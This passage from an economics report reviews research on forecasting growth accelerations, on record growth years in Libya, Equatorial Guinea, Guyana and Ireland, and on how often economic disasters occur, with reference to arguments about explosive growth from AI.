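Only 18.8% of reforms led to an acceleration, and 85.5% of accelerations came without a reform. To allow for lags and imprecise dating, Hausmann and colleagues counted a reform as a success if an acceleration began anywhere from one year before it to five years after it. At a rate of 2.8% a year, a country picked at random would have an acceleration in such a seven-year span about 18% of the time. The true benchmark is probably a little lower, since some of these spans run past 1992, but knowing about a reform seems to have helped forecasters very little.

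They also combined the signals in a probit, a regression that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a country was within a year of the start of an acceleration. The average predicted probability was 6.6%. A regime change added 5.3 percentage points and an external shock added 4.4. Moves towards autocracy added 10.8 points and moves towards democracy only 2.9, which was hard to explain. Economic reform added 2.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

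The model's average predicted probability for the accelerations that actually happened was 10.1%. Hausmann and colleagues calculated this on the data they had used to fit the model, so forecasts of new accelerations would presumably have been worse.

The signals may have predicted poorly because the list mixes lasting accelerations with brief ones. Hausmann and colleagues therefore ran separate regressions for the two kinds. Economic reform helped to predict the accelerations that lasted, while external shocks and financial liberalisation mainly came before those that did not. This makes economic sense, but the regression for lasting accelerations covered only 12 cases.

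### A coding error and newer data

Jong-A-Pin and de Haan (2008), in *Growth Accelerations and Regime Changes*, found that the result for regime changes did not hold. They obtained the original data and saw that Hausmann and colleagues had counted any change in the Polity score as a regime change. Egypt in 1976, for example, counted because its score had moved by one point. This happened because the Polity manual wrongly stated that one variable recorded only changes of three points or more.

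After the correction, regime changes preceded 21.7% of accelerations instead of about half. In a regression with the original specification, the effect of a regime change fell from 4.4 points to 1.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of regime changes followed by an acceleration hardly changed, at 13.8%, because small political shifts had predicted accelerations about as poorly as large ones.

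Jong-A-Pin and de Haan also show that the signals contributed little to the model's fit. The original regressions had a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.05 to 0.08, but they included a separate term for every calendar year. These terms absorb worldwide good and bad years, which a forecaster would not know in advance. Jong-A-Pin and de Haan dropped the year terms from most of their corrected regressions, and those regressions had a pseudo-R² of 0.01 or 0.02.

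The list of accelerations also depends on the data used. *Good Estimation or Good Luck?* (Xu 2011), a dissertation at the London School of Economics, applied the filter to two newer sets of output data. Only 45 of the 83 accelerations appeared in all the datasets, even when starting dates were allowed to differ by two years. The largest acceleration on the original list was Haiti's in 1990, with growth of 12.7% a year. In the newer data, Haiti's output per person shrank over the same period, by 1.2% a year in one dataset and 4.5% in the other. Chad's growth of 7.3% a year from 1973 also became a steep decline. Of the 37 accelerations that had lasted, only 12 held up in the newer data.

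Xu also recoded the regime changes from scratch and, contrary to Jong-A-Pin and de Haan, found that moves towards autocracy still predicted accelerations. Reforms and external shocks were no longer significant in the data common to both new sources. Xu could not reconstruct the measure of external shocks. It seemed to lack the five-year window that the article describes, which may be why the hit rate for shocks is so low.

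The base rate changed much less than the list of accelerations did. For 1957 to 2001, one of Xu's datasets has 128 accelerations in 125 countries and the other has 161 in 137. That is at least 2.3% and 2.6% a year, close to the original 2.7%, and the rates would be higher if years in which a new acceleration was not possible were excluded.

### Volatility and false accelerations

In *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues criticise the filter for treating steady and erratic economies alike. In their data, it finds no acceleration in India, because India's growth never rose by 2 percentage points within the required window. It finds two in Zimbabwe, starting in 1968 and 2008, each the result of one or two very good years after a downturn.

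Growth in poor countries is volatile enough to cause many such errors. Consider a country whose growth always varies around the same 2% average, with the 5.9-point volatility typical of developing countries. By the square-root rule, its seven-year average has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. In about one year in six, the next seven years would pass both the 3.5% test and the 2-point test by chance. With the 2.7-point volatility typical of industrial countries, this would happen in about one year in thirty. The condition on earlier output would remove some of these cases, and not all of the 5.9-point volatility is noise. Still, some of the accelerations on the list are probably luck, and no signal could have predicted those.

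Hausmann and colleagues chose not to require that accelerations be statistically significant, because two countries with identical accelerations would then be classified differently if one of them was more volatile. They reported that almost all of the 83 were significant anyway, but they had picked each starting year for its good fit, which makes such tests too easy to pass.

Gootjes and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each country, a weighted average of the mean and standard deviation of its growth. They define an acceleration as a spell of at least eight years above this threshold, allowing for short dips. From 1951 to 2023 they find 134 accelerations across 110 countries, including India's from 2003 to 2019, and none in Zimbabwe. Their method describes the past better but is no more useful for forecasting, because the threshold depends on the country's whole record, including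 the years after an acceleration starts. Gootjes and colleagues conclude that there is still no consensus on what triggers accelerations.

### More signals and machine learning

Perhaps the signals failed because there were too few of them. In the Harvard working paper *Growth Accelerations Strategies*, Peruzzi and Terzi (2018) tested fourteen variables on 135 accelerations between 1962 and 2002. They flagged a variable whenever its change in a given year was among the largest 5% in that country's history. A fall in inflation from 13.9% to 9.7% counted as a large change in South Africa in 1993 but would have been routine in Mexico.

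With this wider net, 80% of accelerations had at least one flag in the starting year or the two years before, and 59% followed a large change in economic policy. The link is real, since in each of the 500 random sets of country-years that Peruzzi and Terzi drew from the same regions and decades, more cases lacked a flag than among the actual accelerations. However, the wider net also catches more false alarms.

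| Large change in | Accelerations that it preceded | Changes that an acceleration followed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Structural reform | 45.2% | 10.9% |
| Inflation or exchange rate | 40.0% | 11.4% |
| Terms of trade or export demand | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Income from natural resources | 23.0% | 12.4% |
| Democracy or end of a conflict | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| Investment | 9.6% | 5.6% |

Even the best of these signals was a false alarm seven times out of eight. Peruzzi and Terzi also looked at sequences of changes. In the most successful sequence, structural reform came first, then a change in inflation or the exchange rate, then a rise in investment. An acceleration followed this sequence 18.8% of the time, though some of that success was probably luck because it was the best of many combinations. They also found that adding steps to a sequence usually brought little or no reliable improvement.

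They describe their best two-step combinations, with hit rates of 10% to 12%, as roughly an eightfold improvement on the base rate of 1.43% a year. This overstates the improvement, because the hit rates cover three calendar years and the base rate covers one. Over three years the base rate is 4.2%, so the improvement is closer to threefold. The hit rates also leave out countries that never had an acceleration, which inflates them further.

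Peruzzi and Terzi also used a clustering algorithm, a machine-learning method that groups similar cases. One large group of accelerations followed a boom in natural resources, often together with policy changes, and another followed policy changes of several kinds. A group of 27 had no flag. They applied the algorithm only to accelerations, so the groups cannot show how often the same conditions occurred without one.

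Machine-learning forecasts of growth itself have had mixed results. *Machine-learned patterns suggest that diversification drives economic development* (2018) describes a flexible statistical model that predicts changes in income per person and in two measures of a country's exports. Its average R² was 0.042 on the data used to fit the model and −0.031 on later years. A negative R² means that the predictions were less accurate than predicting the average change in those later years, which nobody could have known beforehand. The model was more accurate than a forecast that repeated the average change from earlier years. Neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees) did no better than the model, despite a long search for good settings.

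*Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data* (2022) reports more encouraging results. It plots countries by income and technological standing and forecasts where each will move over the next five years. Its average error in forecasting income per person was more than 35% smaller than the IMF's. But a country's income in five years is mostly its income today plus a few years of ordinary growth, so a method can do well on this test without predicting any turning points.

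Random forests have also been better at distinguishing fast-growing countries from slow-growing ones than at identifying when a country's growth changes. In *Stages of development and evolving constraints to growth*, the variables that best separate the two groups among low-income countries are demographics, macroeconomic stability, education and transport infrastructure. Most of these change slowly. They might help identify which countries could grow fast, but a population structure or road network that was much the same in 1975 and 1980 cannot explain why growth took off in 1978.

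### The country and the date

The base rate of growth accelerations gives only a rough forecast of how many will occur. Between 1957 and 1979, accelerations began in 3.3% of eligible country-years. At that rate, about 34 would have begun in the 1980s, or 29 if the rate excludes the 1950s, when few countries had data and Europe was still recovering from the war. Only 16 began, and chance would typically move such a count by just five or six, so the base rate itself had fallen in what was a terrible decade for poor countries.

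Predicting which countries would accelerate was much harder. If all 110 countries had faced the same 2.7% chance of an acceleration in every eligible year, about 59 would have had at least one and about 19 would have had two or more. The actual numbers were 60 and 23. The accelerations were distributed across countries almost as if at random, apart from a slight tendency for the same countries to accelerate more than once.

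Predicting the date was harder still, because even a correct signal left a span of three to seven years in which growth might take off. A forecaster who always predicted that a country would have no acceleration in the next ten years would have been right about three times in four, but would have missed the accelerations in South Korea, Indonesia and China.

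## The fastest years on record: war recoveries, oil and accounting

The growth accelerations since the 1950s added an average of 4.7 percentage points to a country's yearly growth. A few economies have grown much faster than that for a year or more, and some have passed the 30% that would count as explosive for the whole world. Libya passed 30% while recovering from a war, and Equatorial Guinea and Guyana did when they began to pump newly discovered oil. Ireland came close in 2015, when multinational companies moved assets onto the books of their Irish units. The table gives growth in output per person, except for Ireland, where it gives growth in total GDP.

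| Country | Growth before | Fastest year | Peak-relative growth that year | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1.8% a year in 2000–10, −49% in 2011 | 92% (2012) | none | −20% in 2013, −25% in 2014 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 15% a year in 1991–95 | 140% (1997) | 140% | 17% a year to 2008, then −5.8% a year to 2024 |
| Guyana | 3.0% a year in 2009–19 | 62% (2022) | 62% | 33% in 2023, 43% in 2024 |
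| Ireland | 7% in 2014 (current prices) | 26% (2015) | about 25% | about 5% in 2016 |

### Libya's recovery from war

The 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi stopped most of Libya's oil production. In FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, a World Bank series, output per person fell from $12,914 in 2010 to $6,570 in 2011, then rose to $12,599 in 2012. It grew 92% in 2012 but was still 2% below its 2010 level and 37% below its 1979 peak. Growth relative to the previous peak, a measure also used in a 2026 bet on growth, was therefore zero.

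Growth could be this fast because the wells and the people who ran them were still there. Oil and gas output rose from an average of 166,000 barrels a day during the fighting to more than 1.52 million by June 2012, according to Libya Business News (2012). Anyone who knew that the war had ended could predict a rebound, but its size was harder to predict.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | 2012 | 2013 |
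|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | IMF | 69.7% | 20.5% |
| May 2012 | IMF | 76.3% | |
| May 2012 | Libya's economy minister | 12% | |
| 2012 | OECD | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| July 2012 | IMF | 116.6% | 16.5% |
| November 2012 | IMF | 122% | 17% |
| May 2013 | IMF | 104.5% (estimate) | 20.2% |
| | Growth in the World Bank's current series | 86.8% | −18.0% |

The first IMF forecast comes from the IMF's *Libya-Concluding Statement of the 2012 Staff Visit* (2012), written when oil and gas production was back to just over half its old level. Zawya (2012) reported both May forecasts. The OECD's *African Economic Outlook 2012* (2012) forecast a far smaller rebound, partly because it estimated the 2011 fall in GDP at only 41.8%. The July forecast is from Libya Business News' *IMF sees Libya economic growth doubling this year* (2012), and the last is from the IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2013). The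 actual figures are for total GDP and come from Worldometer.

Every forecaster expected Libya's economy to grow in 2013, but output fell by 18%. The IMF was still forecasting growth of 20.2% in late May. Then armed groups blockaded the oil ports. Oil output fell 31% in 2013 and another 45% in 2014, according to FRED's *Oil Real GDP Growth in Constant Prices for Libya*. Forecasters could foresee the recovery because they knew how much oil Libya had produced before the war, but they had no similar guide to how long the peace would last.

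Libya also had an earlier record-setting boom after it began exporting oil in the early 1960s. Its output per person grew by 18.6% a year from 1960 to 1970, and by 40% in 1964 alone.

### New oil in Equatorial Guinea and Guyana

Equatorial Guinea was one of the poorest countries in the world when Mobil found a large offshore oil field there in 1995. Production began in 1996. Output per person grew by 60% that year and 140% in 1997, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*, another World Bank series, and by 2008 it was 21 times its 1995 level. All of this growth was beyond earlier peaks. As the fields declined, output per person fell by 61% between 2008 and 2024, to about eight times its 1995 level.

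No one could have predicted this from the country's growth record. Output per person had shrunk by 2.4% a year between 1980 and 1991, and although growth was fast in the early 1990s, it did not suggest that a year of 140% was coming. A forecaster who knew about the discovery would have had about a year's warning.

Forecasters had much more warning of Guyana's growth. ExxonMobil found oil off the country's coast in 2015. The IMF's *Guyana 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018), the fund's regular review of the economy, already included an estimate of the recoverable oil (3.2 billion barrels), a starting date (early 2020) and a production plan (100,000 barrels a day, rising to 300,000 in 2025). Production began in December 2019. Statistical methods that use only past growth would have missed the effect of the oil. Guyana's GDP per person had grown by 3.0% a year over the previous decade, so regression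 to the mean would have suggested growth of between 2% and 3%.

The size of Guyana's boom was harder to predict than its start. The actual growth figures are per person, from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Guyana*, while the forecasts are for total GDP, which grew slightly faster.

| Year | IMF forecast, 2018 | IMF forecast, 2019 | Actual growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29.8% | 85.6% | 43.5% |
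| 2021 | 22.1% | | 18.9% |
| 2022 | 11.8% | | 62.1% |
| 2023 | 27.9% | | 33.0% |

Under the 2018 forecasts, the economy would have been 2.3 times as large in 2023 as in 2019, but output per person alone grew 3.7-fold. Part of the error was in the non-oil economy. IMF staff expected it to grow by 4.9% in 2023, but the World Bank estimates that it grew by 12.3%.

The growth forecast for 2020 almost tripled between the two reports, although expected oil production that year rose only from 100,000 to 102,000 barrels a day. In 2018 the staff had added oil to the official figures in a way they described as conservative and improvised. The IMF's *Guyana 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019) warns in a footnote that the new forecast might be too high because oil output was starting from zero. Small changes in expected production would then make a large difference to growth, as would the price at which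 statisticians value a barrel relative to Guyana's rice, sugar and gold. Output per person took more than two years to rise by the 85% that the staff had forecast for the first year.

Guyana's boom has lasted several years. Output per person rose from $6,279 in 2019 to $33,035 in 2024, an average of 39% a year, and each of those years set a new record. The IMF (2025) put average growth in total GDP at 47% a year from 2022 to 2024. Growth slowed to an estimated 15.4% in 2025, and the World Bank forecasts 16.3% for 2026, 23.5% for 2027 and 21.2% for 2028.

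Guyanese incomes have risen far less than output. Under the contract, 75% of early production goes to the oil companies to cover their costs. The government gets half of the rest plus a 2% royalty, which together come to 14.5% of production. IMF staff expected imported equipment and payments to the companies to offset most of oil's direct effect on the domestic economy. Even so, the economy outside oil grew by 12% to 14% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than China in most years of its boom.

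### Ireland's 26% year

On 12 July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. According to the office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), no OECD economy had ever recorded such an increase. The previous estimate, also made after the year had ended, was 7.8%.

An answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2016) attributed the growth to a small number of large multinationals. Some had moved patents and other intellectual property to Ireland, and the income from those assets then counted as Irish output. Others used contract manufacturing, in which a company based in Ireland pays a factory abroad to make its products. The goods may never enter Ireland, but their sale counts as an Irish export because the Irish company owns them. Aircraft purchases also contributed. RTÉ (2016), the Irish public broadcaster, reported that these changes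 had brought no significant increase in employment.

The peak-relative rule does not filter out Ireland's growth in 2015. According to the Central Statistics Office, GDP at current prices rose from €193.2 billion to €255.8 billion, which is still 30% above the previous peak of €197.3 billion in 2007. Gross national product, which excludes the profits of foreign-owned companies, still grew by 18.7%, according to *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016) from MerrionStreet, the government's news service.

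The Central Statistics Office therefore convened an expert group, which recommended a new measure called modified gross national income, or GNI*. The office's *NIE 2016 FAQS* describes the measure's main use as a denominator for ratios such as debt to income. GNI* excludes the depreciation of relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, as well as the undistributed profits of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. In 2016 it was about a third lower than GDP.

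Nobody forecast Ireland's growth of 26%, but in late 2015 the outgoing central bank governor, Patrick Honohan, warned that multinationals were badly distorting the country's growth figures. He thought that employment, which had been growing by 2% to 3% a year, was a better guide to the recovery, according to The Irish Times.

Moving an asset from one country to another should not change gross world product (GWP) much, because one country's gain offsets another's loss. But a future AI company could raise a single country's GDP by registering valuable software there.

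### Revisions to the figures

Ireland's revision was extreme, but growth figures for single years often change. In *Is Newer Better?* (2013), Johnson, Larson and colleagues compared successive versions of the Penn World Table and found that growth rates differed substantially between them, even though the underlying data were very similar. The differences were greater for yearly growth than for long averages, greater for small countries, and greater for years far from the one in which statisticians had compared prices across countries. Studies that relied on yearly data were therefore less likely to hold up in a newer version than those that used long averages.

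The highest growth rates on record come from small countries in single years. For Libya in 2012, the IMF's first estimate was 104.5%, the World Bank series in CEIC's *Libya Gross Domestic Product* gives 123.1%, and the current version gives 86.8%. The last two differ by 36 percentage points, which is more than the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But when each version's 2012 figure is combined with its own figure for the 2011 collapse, all three put Libya's 2012 output below its 2010 level, by 22%, 15% and 7% respectively.

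Equatorial Guinea's record year also depends on the source. In the Penn World Table data behind FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Equatorial Guinea*, total GDP grew by 95% in 1997, compared with the World Bank's 140% per person. The gap is much smaller for the boom as a whole. From 1995 to 2008, the Penn World Table has total output growing by 25% a year and the World Bank has output per person growing by 26%. (Population growth makes the true gap a few points wider.)

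Population counts can also change. IMF staff put Guyana's population at 782,000 in 2018, and the IMF now puts it at 1.02 million. Part of the difference may be migration, but replacing the first number with the second would lower output per person by 24% without any change in output.

### Fat tails and the size of the economy

Growth rates have fatter tails than the normal distribution, or bell curve, so very good and very bad years are more common than the bell curve implies. Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini showed this for most countries in the OECD, a club of mainly rich economies, in *Are Output Growth-Rate Distributions Fat-Tailed?* (2008). They fitted a family of curves that includes both the normal distribution and the more peaked, fatter-tailed Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a deviation falls exponentially with its size. The tails remained fat after they removed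 outliers and allowed for changes in volatility over time.

The normal and Laplace distributions give very different odds of extreme years. For a country with average growth of 2% and the 5.9-point volatility typical of developing countries, growth of 30% is 4.7 standard deviations above average. The chance of exceeding 30% in a given year is about one in a million under the normal distribution and one in 1,600 under the Laplace distribution. Among 150 such countries, this would happen about once every 6,500 years under the normal distribution and once every 11 years under the Laplace distribution.

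Even the Laplace distribution understates how often this has happened. It implies about six such years among 150 countries since 1960, but Libya, Equatorial Guinea and Guyana alone have had twelve in the World Bank data. Two were recoveries in Libya. The other ten followed the start of large-scale oil production, so treating them as random draws from one distribution is misleading. A forecaster who knew where oil had just been found could have assigned much higher probabilities to a few countries and much lower ones to the rest.

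Larger economies are steadier, but by less than one might expect. In *Scaling the Volatility of GDP Growth Rates* (1998), Canning, Amaral and colleagues found that

volatility ∝ (size of the economy)^(−0.15)

with an uncertainty of 0.03 in the exponent. For an economy a hundred times larger, the formula gives 100^(−0.15) = 0.50, so volatility falls by half. The uncertainty in the exponent gives a range of 0.44 to 0.58. If the larger economy consisted of a hundred independent parts of equal size, the square-root rule would apply and volatility would fall to a tenth. It falls much less, presumably because the parts of an economy buy from one another and share the same banks, government and export prices.

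Under the Laplace distribution, halving volatility from 5.9 to 2.95 points makes growth above 30% about 800 times less likely, at about one in 1.3 million a year. For the United States, where volatility has been 2.4 points since the war, the chance is about one in 30 million. Canning and colleagues also found that growth shocks follow an exponential distribution rather than a normal one, which supports using the Laplace distribution here. But nobody has enough data to check its shape so far from the average. These numbers also assume that future growth comes from the same process as past growth, so they would not apply if a technology changed that process.

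### Small countries as precedents

The case for treating these booms as precedents rests mainly on Guyana, which shows that growth above 30% a year can come from new capacity and last for several years. Its population did not have to grow or learn new skills on a similar scale, because foreign companies brought the equipment and expertise. Arguments for explosive growth from AI also depend on new capacity. Guyana's growth outside oil suggests that the rest of an economy can speed up a great deal when one sector booms.

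The main argument against treating Guyana's oil boom as a precedent for explosive world growth is size. In 2019, IMF staff expected oil and related activity to add about G$711 billion in one year to an economy with a GDP of G$852 billion. No single industry could expand the world economy by a similar proportion. World oil production is about 100 million barrels a day, worth around $2.6 trillion a year at $70 a barrel. Doubling it in a year would add 2% to 3% to gross world product, which is more than $100 trillion. Growth of 30% would require more than ten such additions in the same year.

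Guyana also relied on the rest of the world, which the world as a whole cannot do. It imported its drilling ships and sold its oil abroad at a price that its own production barely affected. If the world's output of any one product rose as fast, its price would probably collapse, and further increases would add less and less to GDP. AI might avoid this limit if it could raise output in most industries at once, including those that make its own equipment, but none of the four countries did anything like that.

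These cases are good evidence that 30% growth is possible in a small open economy, but weak evidence that it is possible in a large one. They are more useful for judging whether forecasters would see such growth coming. Guyana's forecasters knew roughly when the boom would start because they could see the investment and knew how much oil each project would produce. Data centres are also visible before they open, but economists have no agreed way to predict future GDP from computing capacity.

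## Contractions: how often economies shrink and whether forecasters see it coming

Libya's output per person halved in 2011, and Equatorial Guinea's has fallen by more than half since 2008. Contractions on that scale are rare, but smaller ones are common, especially in poor countries. Broadberry and Wallis found in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017) that the poorest countries shrank in almost 38% of years between 1950 and 2011, and the richest in about 16%. Forecasting growth over several decades therefore requires estimating how often output will fall and how much of the loss will be permanent.

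### Economic disasters since 1870

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, define an economic disaster as a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person from peak to trough. Using annual data that start before 1914, they found 152 GDP disasters in a sample of 36 countries and 95 consumption disasters in a sample of 24. By either measure, the chance that a disaster begins is about 3.5% a year, and the average fall is 21% to 22% over three and a half years.

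Consumption disasters are counted separately from GDP disasters because GDP can be misleading in wartime. British GDP rose during both world wars as military spending grew, while consumption per person fell 17% each time. GDP per person then fell 19% after the first war and 15% after the second. American GDP per person fell 16% by 1947 as the government stopped buying weapons, but consumption did not collapse. Some GDP disasters are therefore just declines from an inflated wartime peak, which also distorts growth measured relative to a previous peak.

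The GDP disasters cluster in a few periods. The table leaves out five disasters from the late 1930s, two of them during the Spanish civil war, and includes three countries with incomplete records.

| Period | Disasters in 21 rich (OECD) countries | Average fall | Disasters in 18 other countries | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 to 1913 | 19 | 15% | 26 | 17% |
| First World War | 14 | 24% | 13 | 17% |
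| 1920s | 11 | 16% | 4 | 22% |
| Great Depression | 9 | 21% | 13 | 23% |
| Second World War | 14 | 37% | 11 | 35% |
| After the Second World War, to 2006 | 6 | 13% | 24 | 17% |

If the chance of a disaster is 3.5% a year, a country has a 34% chance of avoiding one for thirty years. Post-war figures alone give a rate of about 0.5% a year in rich countries and 2.2% in the others, which raises the chance of avoiding one to 86% and 51%. Which rate to use is a matter of judgement. Barro and Ursúa prefer the long global record because any one country has too few disasters to learn from. One reason to prefer the post-war rate is that rich countries now have better tools for stopping bank runs and slumps than they had in 1930. But the post-war calm in 21 countries is weaker evidence than it would be if each country's record were independent, because world wars and depressions hit many countries at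 once.

The true rate of contractions was probably higher than the records show, since statistics are often missing for the worst crises. Malaysia and Singapore have figures from 1900 but none for most of the Second World War, so Barro and Ursúa excluded both countries from their main estimates. The historian Angus Maddison's older, widely used dataset had a similar flaw, because it assumed that Mexico's output followed a smooth trend through its revolution and civil war.

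Disasters raised volatility much more than they changed average growth. In the rich countries, average volatility was 3.7 percentage points in 1870–1913, 8.9 in 1914–47 and 2.8 in 1948–2006. Yet output per person grew 1.45% a year in 1914–47, about the same as the 1.41% in 1870–1913. A forecaster in 1913 who extended the past average would have predicted a typical rich country's growth over the next 34 years almost exactly, but would have missed two world wars and the Great Depression. Consumption growth did slow, from 1.4% a year to 1.1%.

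### How much of the loss comes back

A fall from peak to trough does not show whether an economy later returns to its old path. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) estimated how much consumption recovers, using data from 24 countries over more than a century and a model in which a disaster can do both temporary and permanent damage. It found that about half of the fall in consumption later reverses. The working paper version put the average fall at about 30%, with the trough after six years, so a typical disaster leaves consumption around 15% below where it would otherwise have been.

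Financial crises do more lasting damage to output than civil wars. Cerra and Saxena's *Growth Dynamics* (2008) followed output in 190 rich and poor countries and found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant rebound after financial crises. In that sample, according to their *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018), a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, led to a lasting loss of about 5% of output, and a banking crisis to one of about 10%. With data for 1974–2012, they found that ordinary recessions also left permanent losses.

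Growth can recover even when the loss of output is permanent. Suppose a country growing 3% a year has a banking crisis, loses 10% of its output and then returns to 3% growth. Its output stays 10% below the old path, and its average growth over a twenty-year period that includes the crisis is 2.5%. To return to the old path, the country would have to grow faster than 3% for a while, and on average this does not happen.

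The pandemic was an exception among rich countries. Output in advanced economies fell 3.9% in 2020 and grew 6.1% in 2021, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). By 2024 it was 8.8% above its 2019 level. Steady growth at the 2019 rate of 1.9% would have put it 9.9% above, so these economies had closed most of the gap with that trend. Their recovery was more like Libya's rebound in 2012 than the aftermath of a banking crisis.

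Aguiar and Gopinath (2007), in *Emerging Market Business Cycles*, argue that most fluctuations in emerging economies are shocks to trend growth. Their evidence is how people's spending responds to changes in income. Suppose a country's income falls from 100 to 95. If people expect the fall to last one year, they can borrow 5 at an interest rate of 4% and consume about 0.2 less every year to cover the interest. If they expect income to stay at 95, they have to cut consumption by 5. If they expect growth to slow as well, they cut it by more than 5, because the loss of income would grow each year.

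In emerging economies, consumption swings more than income, and countries tend to borrow less from abroad in slumps. Consumption is steadier in small rich economies. Aguiar and Gopinath inferred from this that people in emerging economies are reacting to changes in trend growth. If so, a bad year there would be a much worse sign for the next decade than a bad year in Canada.

The same spending pattern could arise if foreign lenders raise interest rates or stop lending during a slump, because people must then cut consumption even when they expect income to recover. García-Cicco, Pancrazi and Uribe (2010), in *Real Business Cycles in Emerging Countries?*, estimated both kinds of model on more than a century of data from Argentina and Mexico. Trend shocks alone explained the data poorly, and they hardly mattered once the model included changes in borrowing costs and other financial frictions.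 This weakens the inference from consumption but does not explain the large shifts in average growth that Pritchett and others found in poor countries.

### Growing years and shrinking years

Broadberry and Wallis wanted to know how much contractions matter for growth over fifty years or more. They split average growth per person, g, into

g = f₊ × g₊ + f₋ × g₋

where f₊ and f₋ are the shares of years in which output per person grows and shrinks, and g₊ and g₋ are the average growth rates in those years. The two products are the contributions of growing and of shrinking, and g₋ is negative.

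Britain is their main historical case, because it was the first country to achieve modern economic growth. (The products in the table differ slightly from the reported contributions because of rounding.)

| | 1700–50 | 1800–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years growing | 50% | 61% |
| Growth in those years | 4.76% | 3.00% |
| Contribution of growing | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Share of years shrinking | 50% | 39% |
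| Growth in those years | −4.31% | −2.73% |
| Contribution of shrinking | −2.15 | −1.05 |
| Growth in all years | 0.23% | 0.79% |

Britain's average annual growth rate rose by 0.56 percentage points between the two periods, even though the economy grew more slowly in the years when it expanded. The contribution of growing years to the average fell by 0.53 points, but shrinking years reduced it by 1.10 points less.

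The same thing happened in 18 countries in Europe and the New World, where the share of years in which the economy shrank fell from about a third before 1950 to an eighth afterwards. Growth in the other years slowed almost everywhere, but average growth rose. Similarly, since 1950 poorer countries have grown faster than rich ones in the years when they grew, but they have caught up little because they lose more in the years when they shrink.

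Broadberry and Wallis conclude that long-run growth improved mainly because economies shrank less, not because they grew faster. Their arithmetic is right, but it does not establish the cause, because a fall in volatility makes good years less good and bad years less bad even if average growth does not change. A bell curve with an average of 0.23% and a volatility of 5.7 points closely reproduces the British figures for 1700–50, and one with an average of 0.79% and a volatility of about 3.6 points reproduces those for 1800–70. If volatility had fallen this much while the average stayed at 0.23%, the contribution of shrinking would have improved from −2.15 to about −1.30, and the contribution of growing would have fallen by the same amount. About three quarters of the improvement in shrinking would therefore have occurred without any rise in average growth.

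What needs explaining is therefore why Britain's average rose while its swings became smaller. Broadberry and Wallis considered several causes:

- **Less farming.** Harvests are erratic, and agriculture's share of British output fell from more than 45% in 1381 to 22% in 1841. But applying the 1841 shares to each sector's record in 1270–1348 raises the growth of total output only from 0.16% to 0.19% a year. Keeping the 1381 shares and applying each sector's record in 1800–70 raises it to 1.74%.
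- **Technology.** Steady technical progress should lift good and bad years alike, and Broadberry and Wallis object that the good years became slower. They also note that the growth of total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour, capital and skills) rose only from 0.05% a year in 1760–80 to 0.35% in 1831–73. The first objection fails if volatility fell at the same time, but the second still limits how much technology can explain.
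- **War.** Wars make shrinking more frequent and deeper, and recoveries then make growing years faster. Over the long run the two have largely offset each other.

They regard institutions as the underlying cause. In many societies, powerful groups keep the peace because each receives privileges that fighting would destroy, and the rules differ according to who someone is. These arrangements hold only within a narrow range of conditions, so a shock can bring down the political order as well as the economy. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of institutions is hard to separate from the effect of becoming rich, since rich countries have both steadier institutions and steadier growth.

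### Volatility and average growth

If shrinking holds countries back, volatile countries should grow more slowly on average. Ramey and Ramey (1995), in *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth*, found this in a sample of 92 countries. Growth was about 0.15 percentage points a year slower for each additional point of volatility. At that rate, the gap in volatility between a typical developing country (5.9 points) and a typical industrial one (2.7 points) corresponds to a difference in growth of about half a point a year. The link became stronger when they controlled for investment, education and other standard influences on growth.

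Saxena and Cerra (2005), in an earlier version of *Growth Dynamics*, also found that volatile countries grew more slowly. Their explanation, which fits the split between growing and shrinking years, is that poorer countries catch up with richer ones in expansions, but wars and crises undo this, and trend output does not recover on average.

Chatterjee and Shukayev (2006), in *Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?*, repeated Ramey and Ramey's test of the link between growth and volatility and found that the result depended on which countries they included and how they defined growth. Ramey and Ramey had measured growth as the change in the logarithm of output. This builds in a negative relationship between growth and volatility, because an economy that falls 20% and then rises 20% has an average growth rate of zero but ends up 4% smaller. The average of the logarithmic changes is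 lower than the ordinary average by about σ²/2, where σ is volatility as a fraction. That comes to 0.17 points at a volatility of 5.9 points and 0.04 at 2.7, and the difference accounts for a little over a quarter of the half-point gap. The logarithmic measure is still the relevant one for estimating how large an economy will be in thirty years.

The long record doesn't support a negative link between growth and volatility either. Across the 35 countries for which Barro and Ursúa report both figures, from 1870 or later to 2006, the correlation between average growth and volatility is +0.29. It is about 0.1 without Taiwan and South Korea, which both had terrible wars and long booms. Colombia had the lowest volatility, at 2.3 points, and grew 2.4% a year. Uruguay's volatility was 7.9 points and it grew 1.4% a year, while Taiwan's was 8.1 points and it grew 3.9%. Poor and unstable countries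 rarely have data going back so far, so the sample is mostly countries that eventually did fairly well, which may hide a link.

*Growth and Volatility* (Imbs, 2007) found that the relationship can reverse within countries, where faster-growing industries tend to be more volatile. Volatility is therefore a poor predictor of growth by itself. A forecaster also needs to know whether a country's volatility comes from frequent wars and banking crises, which do lasting harm, or from dependence on new industries whose output swings a lot as they grow.

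### The record of recession forecasts

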